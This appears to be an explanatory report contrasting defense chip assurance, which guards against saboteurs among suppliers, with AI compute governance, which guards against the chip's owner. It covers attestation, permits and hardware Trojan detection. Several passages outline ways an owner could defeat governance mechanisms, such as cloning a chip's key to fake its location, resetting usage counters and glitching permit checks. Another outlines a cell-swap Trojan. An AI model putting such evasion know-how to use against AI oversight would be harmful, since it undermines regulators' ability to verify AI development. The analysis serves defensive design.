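# Inverted threat models in defense chip assurance and AI compute governance

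## What are defense chip assurance and AI compute governance?

Defense chip assurance means checking that the chips in weapons, satellites and military networks do what their designers intended, and nothing that an enemy has added. AI compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it runs on ("compute" means computing power). Governments already do this in part by restricting who may buy the most advanced chips. Another approach, mostly still at the proposal stage, would build features into chips that report on how their owners use them, or limit that use.

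Defense chip assurance and AI compute governance both deal with tampering and use much the same engineering, but the suspect differs. A defense ministry owns its chips and worries about the companies that made them. An AI regulator needs the chipmaker's help and worries about the company that owns the chips. A threat model states what needs protection, for whom and against whom, and the one for AI compute governance is nearly the reverse of the one for defense.

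### From design to data center

Many people and companies work on a chip before anyone runs a program on it. For example, Nvidia sells the H100 processor to data centers for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in code, and design software from specialist vendors turns the code into a layout for some 80 billion transistors. Design teams usually buy some finished blocks of the circuit from other firms, and sometimes from the factory. When a block comes from the factory, the team may see only its size and connections, according to the glossary of *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a technical report from the US National Security Agency.

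A mask shop, often part of the factory, turns the layout into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then builds the layers on silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for Nvidia's AI chips, and it uses lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Packaging engineers cut the wafer into separate dies and mount the processor and its memory side by side on a connecting layer. Test engineers, at the same company or another, discard the parts that fail.

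The chip also gets its cryptographic keys during manufacture. It keeps a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of what such hardware can and cannot yet do, reports that the manufacturer fuses keys into the H100's silicon. If a machine on the production line generates the private key and copies it into the chip, whoever runs that machine could keep a copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore prefer a chip that generates its own key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else.

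Server builders then mount the finished chip on boards, distributors store and ship it, and a cloud company or AI developer installs it and runs it for perhaps three years. In this report, a supplier is any party that designs, makes, packages, tests or delivers the chip before the owner receives it. The owner is the party that holds and runs the chip, even if it lacks legal title.

### Why defense ministries worry

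A military chip takes the same route, and a saboteur could tamper with the chip at almost any point. The NSA lists vendors, computer networks, design centers and fabrication plants as places where an adversary might gain access, along with shipment, storage, assembly, testing and use in the field. The adversary could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture. It could be extra circuitry that waits for a trigger and then shuts down a radar, or just slightly narrower spacing between wires, which makes the part wear out early.

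Hardware assurance addresses that worry. The NSA, in wording adapted from the Defense Acquisition University, defines it as "an evidence-supported level of confidence" that a device and its configuration are free of unexpected characteristics and unintended behavior caused by an adversary's influence, or by known vulnerabilities through which an adversary could influence the system. Such behavior ranges from lower reliability to denial of service to complex changes in function. The NSA wrote the definition for custom and configurable chips, the kind that military programs order for themselves. It does not require proof, and it leaves ordinary defects to quality control unless an adversary could exploit them.

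Engineers usually sort the possible harms under three properties:

- Confidentiality means that secrets in the chip or its design stay secret. A foreign factory that receives the layout of a classified processor can study it.
- Integrity means that the chip does what its design specifies, without additions or planted weaknesses.
- Availability means that the chip works when its owner needs it. Defense planners have a second kind of availability in mind as well: that somebody will still sell them the part in wartime, or late in the long life of a weapon system.

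The worry about sabotage took its modern form when chipmaking moved offshore. A task force had called semiconductor manufacturing a national security problem in 1987, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, but its subject was the competitiveness of American chipmakers, who faced strong competition from Japanese firms. The landmark report on sabotage is *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) begins its summary of past studies of the military chip supply with this report.

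The Board described how chip companies that had once done everything from product definition to final test were contracting the stages out to specialists. A full-scale factory cost close to three billion dollars, so it made sense for a few foundries to build them and spread the cost over many customers. Several governments, mostly in Asia, offered tax holidays and cheap capital to attract foundries, and Taiwan already held about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The Board expected 59 plants worldwide to be using the newest wafer size by the end of 2005, 16 of them in the United States. It thought the Pentagon could count on one of those 16 for trusted chips, and possibly as many as three.

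The Pentagon had little say in this. Its purchases made up 1 or 2% of the chip market, down from 7% in the 1970s. It seldom bought chips directly. Subsystem designers chose them, and even the main contractors knew little about where the parts in their products came from. The Board wrote that the result would have counted as "a major triumph of an adversary nation's strategy" if the United States had not contributed so much to the shift.

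The Board also held that nobody can add trust to a chip after fabrication, because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering can reliably detect an unwanted alteration. It based its argument on what an adversary with access to a foreign factory could do, and its executive summary cites no chip that anyone had sabotaged. For a buyer of missile parts, that opportunity was reason enough to act. The Pentagon had already opened its Trusted Foundry program in 2004 (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). That program relies on accredited suppliers and cleared staff. A later approach, quantifiable assurance, involves checking the data that commercial design and manufacturing produce for signs of sabotage.

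### Why AI policy looks to chips

AI regulators turned to chips because they had rules they could not check. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling has continued. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Ansari points out that regulators who use such thresholds depend on figures reported by the developers themselves. In both cases the regulator loses track of the chip once the maker has sold it.

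Chips are still easier to regulate than the other inputs to an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but only one party can hold a given chip at a time. Big training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, and the arithmetic a chip performs can be counted. Regulators would also have few firms to deal with. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML among a few equipment makers. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (about one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for those chips would therefore leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

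Compute governance could also use features built into the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for this. It argued that leading chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, which companies use to keep unauthorized apps off phones or to check that servers haven't been compromised. It also acknowledged that manufacturers had not generally designed those features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

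### Secure boot, attestation and tampering

Most proposals for governing AI through chips reuse a few standard parts, including secure boot and trusted execution environments. With secure boot, a chip checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and does not start if the signature is wrong. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor. Nothing outside it is supposed to be able to read or alter the code and data inside, not even the operating system or the machine's owner.

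Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, state or software, which a distant party can check. Nvidia offers a working example in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-center operators. As Nvidia describes it, the process has four steps:

1. A program on the server collects measurements from the chip while it runs.
2. The chip's own certificates, which trace back to Nvidia, serve to sign those measurements.
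3. The program sends the signed evidence to an Nvidia server over a secure channel.
4. The server compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass means the chip is genuine and its configuration matches a known-good one, but it doesn't show what the owner is computing.

All of this depends on the private key staying private, and the owner has physical access to the chip. A second set of terms therefore describes physical protection. A tamper-resistant design makes tampering costly, for example by embedding parts in material that is hard to work with. As O'Gara and colleagues define it, this puts an attack beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident design doesn't prevent tampering, but it leaves traces that an inspector can spot quickly and cheaply. A tamper-responding design reacts to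 the intrusion, usually by erasing its keys, and some commercial security modules already do this.

### What exists in late 2026

A governance mechanism is a feature in or around an AI chip that reports on, verifies or limits how or where someone uses it. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 of them by readiness, including administrative tools such as billing records and export controls as well as technical ones. The ready ones are mostly administrative, and the ones a treaty between rivals would most need are the least mature. Four mechanisms come up constantly.

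Location verification lets a distant party check where a chip is, typically by timing how long the chip takes to answer a signed message. It is the closest to routine use. By around December 2025, Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's position from its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia presented the wider service as optional. Nvidia's description of the version now on general release lists inventory, health alerts and attestation but not a location check by signal timing, so that feature may not have been released.

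No US law yet requires any such check. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 text of the bill that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The method could be a signal from the chip, but inspections or written assurances from companies might also qualify. In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The industry group in that headline had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told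 him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking is feasible.

Attested reports about training would let a developer prove facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used or which data went into it, without handing over the model. Intel (2026) offers part of this through remote attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, singly or in groups, which establishes that the machines are genuine and in a known state. Producing a trustworthy account of what thousands of such machines did over a training run is much harder, and Ansari classes it as a research problem.

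Usage metering measures how much work a chip does. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, but they exist for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset performance counters of this kind, which makes them useless against an owner who wants to under-report. According to Ansari, no one has yet built a working prototype of a meter that the owner cannot tamper with.

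Licensing would let a chip run at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed permit, which a regulator or the manufacturer would renew. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock functions already present in the processor they bought. A permit that a government can decline to renew is still a proposal for AI chips.

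## Whom does each protect, and against whom?

In AI compute governance, a permit that a government can decline to renew makes sense only if the company holding the chip might want to run it without one. Defense ministries instead suspect the chip's suppliers. The table shows this reversal in its simplest form, contrasting a hostile supplier with a hostile owner.

| | Defense chip assurance | AI compute governance |
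|---|---|---|
| Protected party | The owner, and the people who rely on the weapon or network | The regulator, and the public or treaty partners behind it |
| Adversary | A supplier, or an enemy agent inside one | The owner |
| When it has access | Before delivery | After delivery |
| For how long | As long as its own stage of the work lasts | The chip's working life, perhaps three years |
| What it can touch | Design files, masks, wafers, packages or test equipment, depending on the stage | The finished chip, its firmware, board, power supply and network connection |
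| What it knows | Often the design in detail | Little about the design at first |
| What it wants | A chip that seems normal until it fails, leaks secrets or wears out | A chip that runs at full speed while it reports falsely or ignores a limit |
| Need to hide | Always, or the buyer rejects the chip | Only if it fears the penalty |
| Does the owner help inspectors? | Yes, since the inspectors work for the owner | Only as far as law, contract or treaty compels |

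### What each adversary can do

A hostile supplier has one chance to sabotage a chip. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. A saboteur can add a Trojan circuit only during design, the integration of bought-in blocks, or manufacturing, and can't fix a mistake once the chip reaches packaging. The Trojan has to get through testing and any checks the buyer runs, so the saboteur changes as little as possible and picks a trigger so rare that testers are unlikely to hit on it. The supplier loses its access at delivery, although the Trojan can still send it secrets or wait for a signal.

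Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer the most dangerous suspect, which is a little surprising given how much defense policy has worried about foreign factories. The designer knows the circuit well enough to choose the rare trigger. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which makes the Trojan easier to detect. On their severity scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6. The scores only rank severity, so they don't measure how much worse 8 is than 6.

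A hostile owner starts with less knowledge. According to Rekhi and colleagues, an end user typically has little insight into a chip's internal functions. But the owner keeps the chips for years, can ruin a few while learning, and can attack the same weak point as often as it likes. This position is well suited to side-channel analysis, which recovers secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use or timing. The white paper places this kind of attack mainly in the use stage. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the tools for more invasive attacks are getting cheaper, including scanning electron microscopes, which can image a circuit, and focused ion beams, which can alter one.

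An owner might use such tools to defeat location verification. If the owner could read a chip's private key, it could load that key onto a second chip, leave the second chip in an approved country to answer the regulator's messages, and ship the first one anywhere. The first chip would still compute perfectly. The two adversaries are alike here, since both want a chip that passes every ordinary test of whether it works.

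The growing complexity of chips helps regulators but hurts defense ministries. O'Gara and colleagues observe that smaller features and more metal layers make it harder for an attacker to find and target a particular security circuit, which helps a regulator who relies on that circuit. The same complexity makes it harder for a defense ministry to find a Trojan.

The owner's change of role matters most during inspection. A ministry can take a few chips from its stock and have a laboratory grind them down layer by layer. A regulator needs the owner's consent or a legal power of entry, and a dishonest owner will try to steer the inspector toward chips it hasn't tampered with. Even an honest owner may resist, because the machines hold trade secrets.

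### Who has described the reversal

No published work appears to make the whole comparison, but O'Gara and colleagues come close to stating the reversal. They write that a major motive for earlier work on chip security was to protect users' privacy and confidentiality against attackers who steal secrets, hijack programs or copy designs. Monitoring AI chips calls for a different threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers." However, they contrast this with chip security in general rather than with defense. They also don't mention that the supplier moves from suspect to protected party as the user becomes a suspect.

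The NSA keeps adding to its guidance on threats from the supplier's side. In August 2026 it published two reports on application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one purpose. One report sorts the threats into 18 categories, including design requirements, computer systems, design software and bought-in circuit blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, describes a list that also includes wafer manufacturing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. These threats all concern what might happen to the chip before it reaches its owner.

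Two other works consider both adversaries without comparing the fields. Rekhi and colleagues place makers and users on one life cycle, but the dishonest user in their example wants to steal the chip's design and has no regulator to evade. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across an AI chip, each of which checks for an up-to-date permit. Ansari, who attributes the design to Petrie, lists the attacks Petrie considered, which include physical tampering, extraction of secrets and compromise of the supply chain. That list is probably the closest anyone has come to a joint threat model, though it is written entirely from the regulator's point of view.

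The reversal doesn't depend on the kind of chip, since the buyer of AI hardware can also be the victim, as in defense. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack in which the buyer trains a neural network, or takes an existing one, and sends it to a hardware manufacturer to be put onto a chip. The malicious manufacturer supplies a chip containing a Trojan. Security checks on the model alone find nothing, because the attack only works once the model runs on that chip.

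Who is protected depends on who can change the rules a mechanism enforces, not on the mechanism itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set those rules. An owner might use the processor to stop thieves from stealing a model, while states might use the same hardware to hold the owner to a treaty.

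Many security features on today's chips address neither adversary. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current trusted execution environments require trusting the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the hardware. These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud customer, whose main worry is other software on a shared machine, and Ansari reports that the H100's features were meant for this kind of sharing. But a defense ministry cannot assume that the manufacturer is trustworthy, and an AI regulator cannot assume that people with physical access will not attack the hardware.

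The word "trusted" is not much use unless one says who trusts whom. A ministry and a regulator could both ask for trusted chips and need quite different products. *Trusted Chips*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that loading too many expectations onto the concept of trust is "bound to fail."

### Three ways to grade an adversary

Nobody has the resources to defend every chip against every attack, so both fields grade the threat. The NSA's scale has three levels of assurance, and a military program starts by assessing the harm that would result if a whole system failed or was subverted. At level 1 the country loses some capability, but essential operations continue. At level 2 the consequences are grave, though backups can take over. At level 3 the failure could spread across many military systems and may threaten the government's existence.

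The program then assesses individual parts. In the NSA's example, an airplane gets level 3, and all its critical components start at that level too. Analysts may then lower the level of parts that matter less, but they can't lower a part's level just because it is simple. Subverting a simple power controller, for example, could be catastrophic. A networked part also can't have a lower level than another part that trusts its messages.

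Each level corresponds to a set of attacks that the chip must withstand, and the NSA describes those attacks by five criteria:

- **Access** means how many ways into the supply chain the attack needs and how well guarded they are. One employee without a security clearance is enough for a level 1 attack. Level 2 covers a cleared employee or a computer network with no outside connection, and level 3 covers several such points at once.
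- **Technology** runs from tools that anyone can get, through techniques that research has shown to be practical, to ones that an adversary could feasibly develop.
- **Investment** is at most about six person-years of expert work at level 1 and 50 at level 2. At level 3 it is a national program.
- **Value of effect** falls as the level rises. Level 1 attacks disable or subvert a system outright, level 2 adds those that plant a weakness for later use, and level 3 adds those that merely degrade performance.
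- **Targetability** falls too. A level 1 attacker controls what the attack hits and when. At level 2 the attack may work on only some systems, which the attacker cannot choose. Level 3 includes blind attacks, whose effects are hard to predict or aim.

Level 1 therefore covers the most likely attacks, which are cheap and useful to the attacker. Each higher level keeps the protections of the one below and adds protection against attacks that cost more or gain the attacker less. The assumed attacker is the same at every level, because the NSA measures every cost relative to the resources of a nation-state.

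The 2024 CNAS report grades the setting in which a governance mechanism has to work, while Ansari's 2026 tiers grade the attackers by type. The CNAS report uses "adversary" neutrally for anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism, including a company that is only trying to get around a regulation.

| | NSA levels | CNAS contexts | Ansari's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scale grades | Attacks, by cost and usefulness | Attackers' spending and fear of discovery | Types of attacker |
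| Lowest | Level 1: cheap, useful, controllable attacks | Minimally adversarial: little spending, strong fear of discovery | Tier 1: commercial actors |
| Middle | Level 2: adds costlier attacks and planted weaknesses | Covertly adversarial: substantial spending, but still a wish to avoid discovery | Tier 2: well-resourced non-state actors |
| Highest | Level 3: adds very costly, weak or blind attacks | Openly adversarial: very large spending, indifference to discovery | Tier 3: nation-states |

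Ansari expects commercial actors to look mostly for logical flaws. They might modify firmware where secure boot is weak, or disguise a training run as other work. Tier 2 actors could add selective physical attacks, such as briefly disturbing the supply voltage as the chip checks its permit. A state with a specialized laboratory could edit circuits or reverse engineer the whole chip. Even a state would struggle to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and Ansari thinks a backdoor planted in the supply chain is the more serious threat from states. A mechanism has to make cheating cost more than compliance for the lower two tiers, while Ansari's proposed standard for states is that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

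The three scales are roughly consistent on effort. A company that spends little on evasion belongs at the bottom of the CNAS and Ansari scales, and its effort might well fit within the NSA's six person-years. A national program belongs at the top of all three.

The NSA treats access as something an attacker must work for, and much of the difference between its levels comes from how hard access is to get, but the owner of an AI chip already has it. An owner that extracts a key from its own chip has an available point of access and chooses its own target and time. It may need only ordinary laboratory equipment, which the NSA counts as existing public technology. If the job took a small team less than six person-years, it would meet the NSA's description of a level 1 attack, the kind that even the least critical systems on the scale must withstand. Access and targetability help distinguish attacks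 in defense, but they hardly distinguish one owner's attack from another's, which leaves mostly cost to tell them apart.

The NSA and CNAS also treat the risk of discovery differently. The NSA puts blind attacks, which carry a significant likelihood of discovery, at level 3 because they offer the attacker too little for the risk and only the most critical systems need protection from them. CNAS puts attackers who don't mind discovery at the top because they are the hardest to stop. Inspections and fines are much less effective against them, so the mechanism has to rely on its own physical resistance to attack.

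The type of attacker doesn't determine which CNAS context applies either. A state that wants to stay in a treaty would be covertly adversarial, despite its laboratories. A smuggling ring with little money and no fear of exposure fits none of the contexts, because in that scheme attackers who spend more also fear exposure less. A regulator would do better to ask separately what an owner can afford and what it stands to lose if caught.

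### One chip, two buyers

Suppose a defense ministry buys an H100-type AI processor to analyze intelligence images in a classified data center, and a private company abroad buys the same model under an export license. The license requires the chip to stay in a named country and to run only with a current permit. CNAS has suggested a similar arrangement, in which firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling would carry an operating permit tied to the export license's terms.

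The ministry must be able to check that:

- the design, including the blocks from other firms, contains nothing an enemy has added;
- the chip in the rack matches that design;
- nobody swapped or altered it during packaging, testing or shipment;
- the firmware is genuine, and no outsider can use it to take over the chip or shut it down.

The ministry would find little official guidance for this purchase. In 2022 the NSA listed guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts, at all three levels, among those available or planned. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page, whose latest entries date from August 2026, has guides for ASICs and field-programmable chips but none for off-the-shelf parts. The new ASIC guidance would not suit the purchase well either. Rambus notes that it mainly addresses single-die packages, while an AI processor shares its package with memory dies.

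The regulator's list for the company's chip is different. It must be able to check that:

- the chip that answers its messages is the one it licensed, and no copy of the key exists elsewhere;
- the chip is in the permitted country;
- the permit is genuine, belongs to this chip and has not served before;
- the chip measures its own use correctly and slows down or stops when the permit runs out;
- nobody has opened or modified it since delivery.

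O'Gara and colleagues describe how to secure the permit. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that the owner cannot change, so a forged permit fails the signature check. The permit names one device, so the owner can't use it on a second chip. Each new permit also has a higher serial number, and the chip rejects any permit numbered lower than the last one it used.

The regulator's list doesn't cover sabotage by the maker. The regulator assumes that the maker is on its side, which may not be true in a treaty between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) add checks for backdoors introduced in the supply chain.

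Defense chip assurance and compute governance call for opposite choices on several design features, including test circuitry. A scan chain lets an engineer read a chip's internal registers, which helps a ministry check what its chip is doing. Rekhi and colleagues describe how attackers use the same access to work out secrets in a locked design, so a regulator would want that access closed before the owner receives the chip.

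The regulator and the ministry also need different behavior from the chip in case of doubt. If a permit fails to arrive, the regulator needs the chip to slow down or stop, because otherwise the owner could keep it running by blocking the connection. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a slow reply to a location check leaves open the possibility that a chip is somewhere forbidden, the regulator can assume that it is. The ministry needs its chip to keep working when the network is down or under attack, and a classified data center may have no outside connection at all.

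The sharpest conflict is over the permit, which the regulator sees as the protection and the ministry sees as a way for somebody else to turn off a military computer. The NSA describes the power to take over or disable capabilities on command as the worst-case failure of hardware assurance. The maker could sell both customers the same silicon and let the ministry control its own permits, much like the guarantee processor with rules set by the owner. The ministry would then have to verify, before accepting the chip, that nobody else held a key that still worked.

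## How does a buyer look for sabotage by a chip's maker, and would the same checks help a regulator?

A ministry that suspects its suppliers can look for sabotage in the design files, in the silicon, and in the electrical behavior of the finished chip. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, lists methods of all three kinds. It also notes that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild, so evidence on how well the checks work comes from Trojans that researchers made themselves.

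### Reviewing the design

Design review happens before there is a chip, so it destroys nothing. The reviewers need the requirements, the code that describes the circuit, the test plans, the design software and every block bought from another firm. NSA guidance from June 2023 sets out the process for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. At level of assurance 3 it includes these steps:

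1. Each function in the code must trace back to an approved requirement. The reviewers reject any function that nobody asked for.
2. Someone other than the author reviews the code in small pieces as the work proceeds.
3. A separate team tests the design and records which parts of the code the tests never reached, since malicious code could sit there.
4. Software compares the final configuration file with the original code. If the two are logically equivalent, the design tools added nothing.

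The guide tells buyers to accept bought-in blocks only as readable code, check that the seller has digitally signed it, and examine it for malicious functions.

Design review can catch a Trojan that a designer or block vendor deliberately inserted, which later checks do badly. It misses anything added after the files leave for the factory, and it can also miss sabotage already in the design. Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* that ordinary verification mainly checks whether a circuit does its job, so it often overlooks weaknesses that a malicious block introduces.

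Reviewers don't always get the code they need to check. The Pentagon required the developers of a new military GPS chip to hand over all their design information, but nondisclosure agreements and disputes over data rights kept out some critical blocks bought from other companies. This made it harder for the government to rebuild and verify the design, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), which presents the findings of an expert panel led by the US Air Force's chief scientist.

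### Comparing the silicon with the layout

A laboratory can check what the factory did by taking a chip apart and comparing it with the layout. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual steps. Technicians remove the package with acid or a milling machine. They often cut straight through one sample to learn each layer's thickness and composition. They then strip another sample layer by layer, image each layer with a scanning electron microscope, and stitch the images together. Software identifies the transistors and wires. The process generally destroys the chip, and the equipment costs millions of dollars.

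At level 3, the NSA asks for this treatment on one part. The laboratory compares every layer with the vendor's layout or with a sample directly from the vendor. If the features are too small for that, the laboratory can work from the back of the chip and image only the transistors and the lowest wiring.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the method on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). The layout of such a chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, with blank filler cells in the gaps. A red team made ten random changes to each chip's file instead of manufacturing sabotaged chips, which would have cost much more. As a result, each chip had a logic cell in four places where its file showed filler, and in six places it had a different logic cell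 from the one in the file. In total, the team altered 40 of 3.4 million cells.

The blue team received the chips and the edited files. It milled open the packages, etched away the silicon from the back, and imaged the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software lined up the images with the files. It checked for added cells by looking for vias (vertical connections that show up as bright dots) where there should have been only filler, and for swapped cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the same type.

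| Generation | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were swapped cells. The false alarms, some caused by dust and debris, are tolerable because a person can check a few hundred suspicious cells. The misses are more worrying, and the study couldn't determine whether they came from blurry images or from cells that actually look alike.

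A real saboteur wouldn't choose cells at random. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to find which swaps would be hardest to see. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to cancel out noise, then compared the via positions of every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs matched exactly at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm, while the 65 nm chip had only near matches. Most of the look-alike pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

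They then showed how a saboteur could use such a pair. In a layout for a small processor at 28 nm, swapping two cells was enough to make the circuit that checks privileges approve every program. Any program could then read protected memory, including cryptographic keys. They did not manufacture the chip. This Trojan would be discovered as soon as an unprivileged program tried something forbidden, and a version that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

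Dorschel and colleagues also built a detector based on via positions, and it found all 40 of the original changes. But sharper images of this kind can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Techniques that reveal differences in the silicon's doping might distinguish them, but at a much higher cost. A designer can more cheaply avoid using these look-alikes, so that a swapped-in cell stands out. At 28 nm, excluding the nine cell types in the five matching pairs worsened area, timing or power by less than 0.05%. Dorschel and colleagues expect more look-alikes in newer generations, although their evidence stops at 28 nm.

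An AI processor would take far longer to image. The H100's main die measures about 814 square millimeters, and its features are much smaller than those of the 28 nm chip in the 2023 study. At that study's pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer. A laboratory could share the work among several microscopes or image only the most sensitive areas. Government laboratories may also be ahead of the published research. Karadağ and colleagues say that research is falling further behind modern chips, and they could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers in their survey.

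Multi-die packages offer more places to hide sabotage. The NSA wants laboratories to examine every die and the connections between them. X-rays can show some of this without opening the package, but *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that in CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method used for the H100, the wiring in the connecting layer is too fine to image easily, and large, dense solder bumps distort the picture. The paper proposes changing package designs to suit the inspection equipment.

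*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a method in which circuitry on one die measures the electrical impedance of the power network it shares with neighboring dies. In the demonstration, the measurements revealed both a Trojan and tampering with the layer that connects the dies. The method uses the programmable logic of FPGA dies, so an AI processor would probably need its own sensing circuits. The buyer would also have to trust the die that takes the measurements.

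### Measuring power and timing

Imaging destroys the chips it checks, but electrical measurements can directly clear the ones a ministry will use. An engineer feeds the same inputs to a suspect chip and a known good one, records their power use, signal delays or electromagnetic emissions, and looks for differences larger than the normal variation between chips. An added circuit draws some current, and a signal passing through it arrives slightly late. Such tests are faster than detailed imaging and can leave the chip intact, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), so they suit screening large deliveries.

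Electrical tests are weakest against small Trojans. A few dormant cells among billions of transistors may change the readings by less than the normal difference between two untampered chips. Engineers can also run unusual inputs, but these are unlikely to activate a Trojan with a rare trigger. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend electrical tests as a cheap routine measure alongside physical inspection. Al Shaikh and colleagues also cite Trojans without a rare trigger that still escape ordinary testing.

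### Why a known good sample is hard to get

Electrical tests and some imaging methods need a chip that the buyer knows to be clean to compare against. A sample straight from the vendor helps against a counterfeiter or a crooked distributor, but not if the vendor is the saboteur. A sample from the same delivery doesn't help either if someone altered the photomask, because every chip printed from that mask carries the same Trojan.

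A laboratory can get around this by measuring several chips before taking them apart. If the images show nothing wrong, the recorded measurements become the reference for the rest of the delivery. The reference is only as reliable as the imaging, which can miss look-alike cells.

A buyer can also use the layout file as the reference instead of a clean chip. The blue team in 2023 did this and took its reference images from other cells on the same chip. But a company that sells off-the-shelf processors has little reason to give customers its layout, which is among its most valuable secrets.

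A Trojan in the original design is also in the layout. The NSA guide states that no comparison with a known good model can expose such a Trojan. The only measure it lists against a malicious change to the FPGA's original design is to consult the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which brings together the Pentagon's hardware assurance laboratories.

### Where the risk lies

The Air Force panel had 27 members from government, defense contractors, the chip industry and universities. Coleman gives the panel's ratings of the risk that an adversary alters a custom military chip at each stage of its life. The panel considered the consequences severe at every stage, so the ratings differ only in how likely an attack is. There seems to be no similar exercise for a hostile owner of AI chips, so the last column below is an inference from when such an owner has access to the chips.

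| Stage | Panel's rating for a military buyer | Opportunity for a hostile owner |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | None without an accomplice at the supplier |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | None without an accomplice |
| Mask making | Medium to low | None without an accomplice |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | None without an accomplice |
| Packaging | High | None without an accomplice |
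| Testing of the finished chip | High | None without an accomplice |
| Configuration and programming | High | Little at the factory, but much once the owner can load firmware |
| Integration into a larger system | Depends on the program | High, since the owner or its contractor installs the chip |
| Operation and maintenance | Depends on the program | High, for as long as the owner has the chip |

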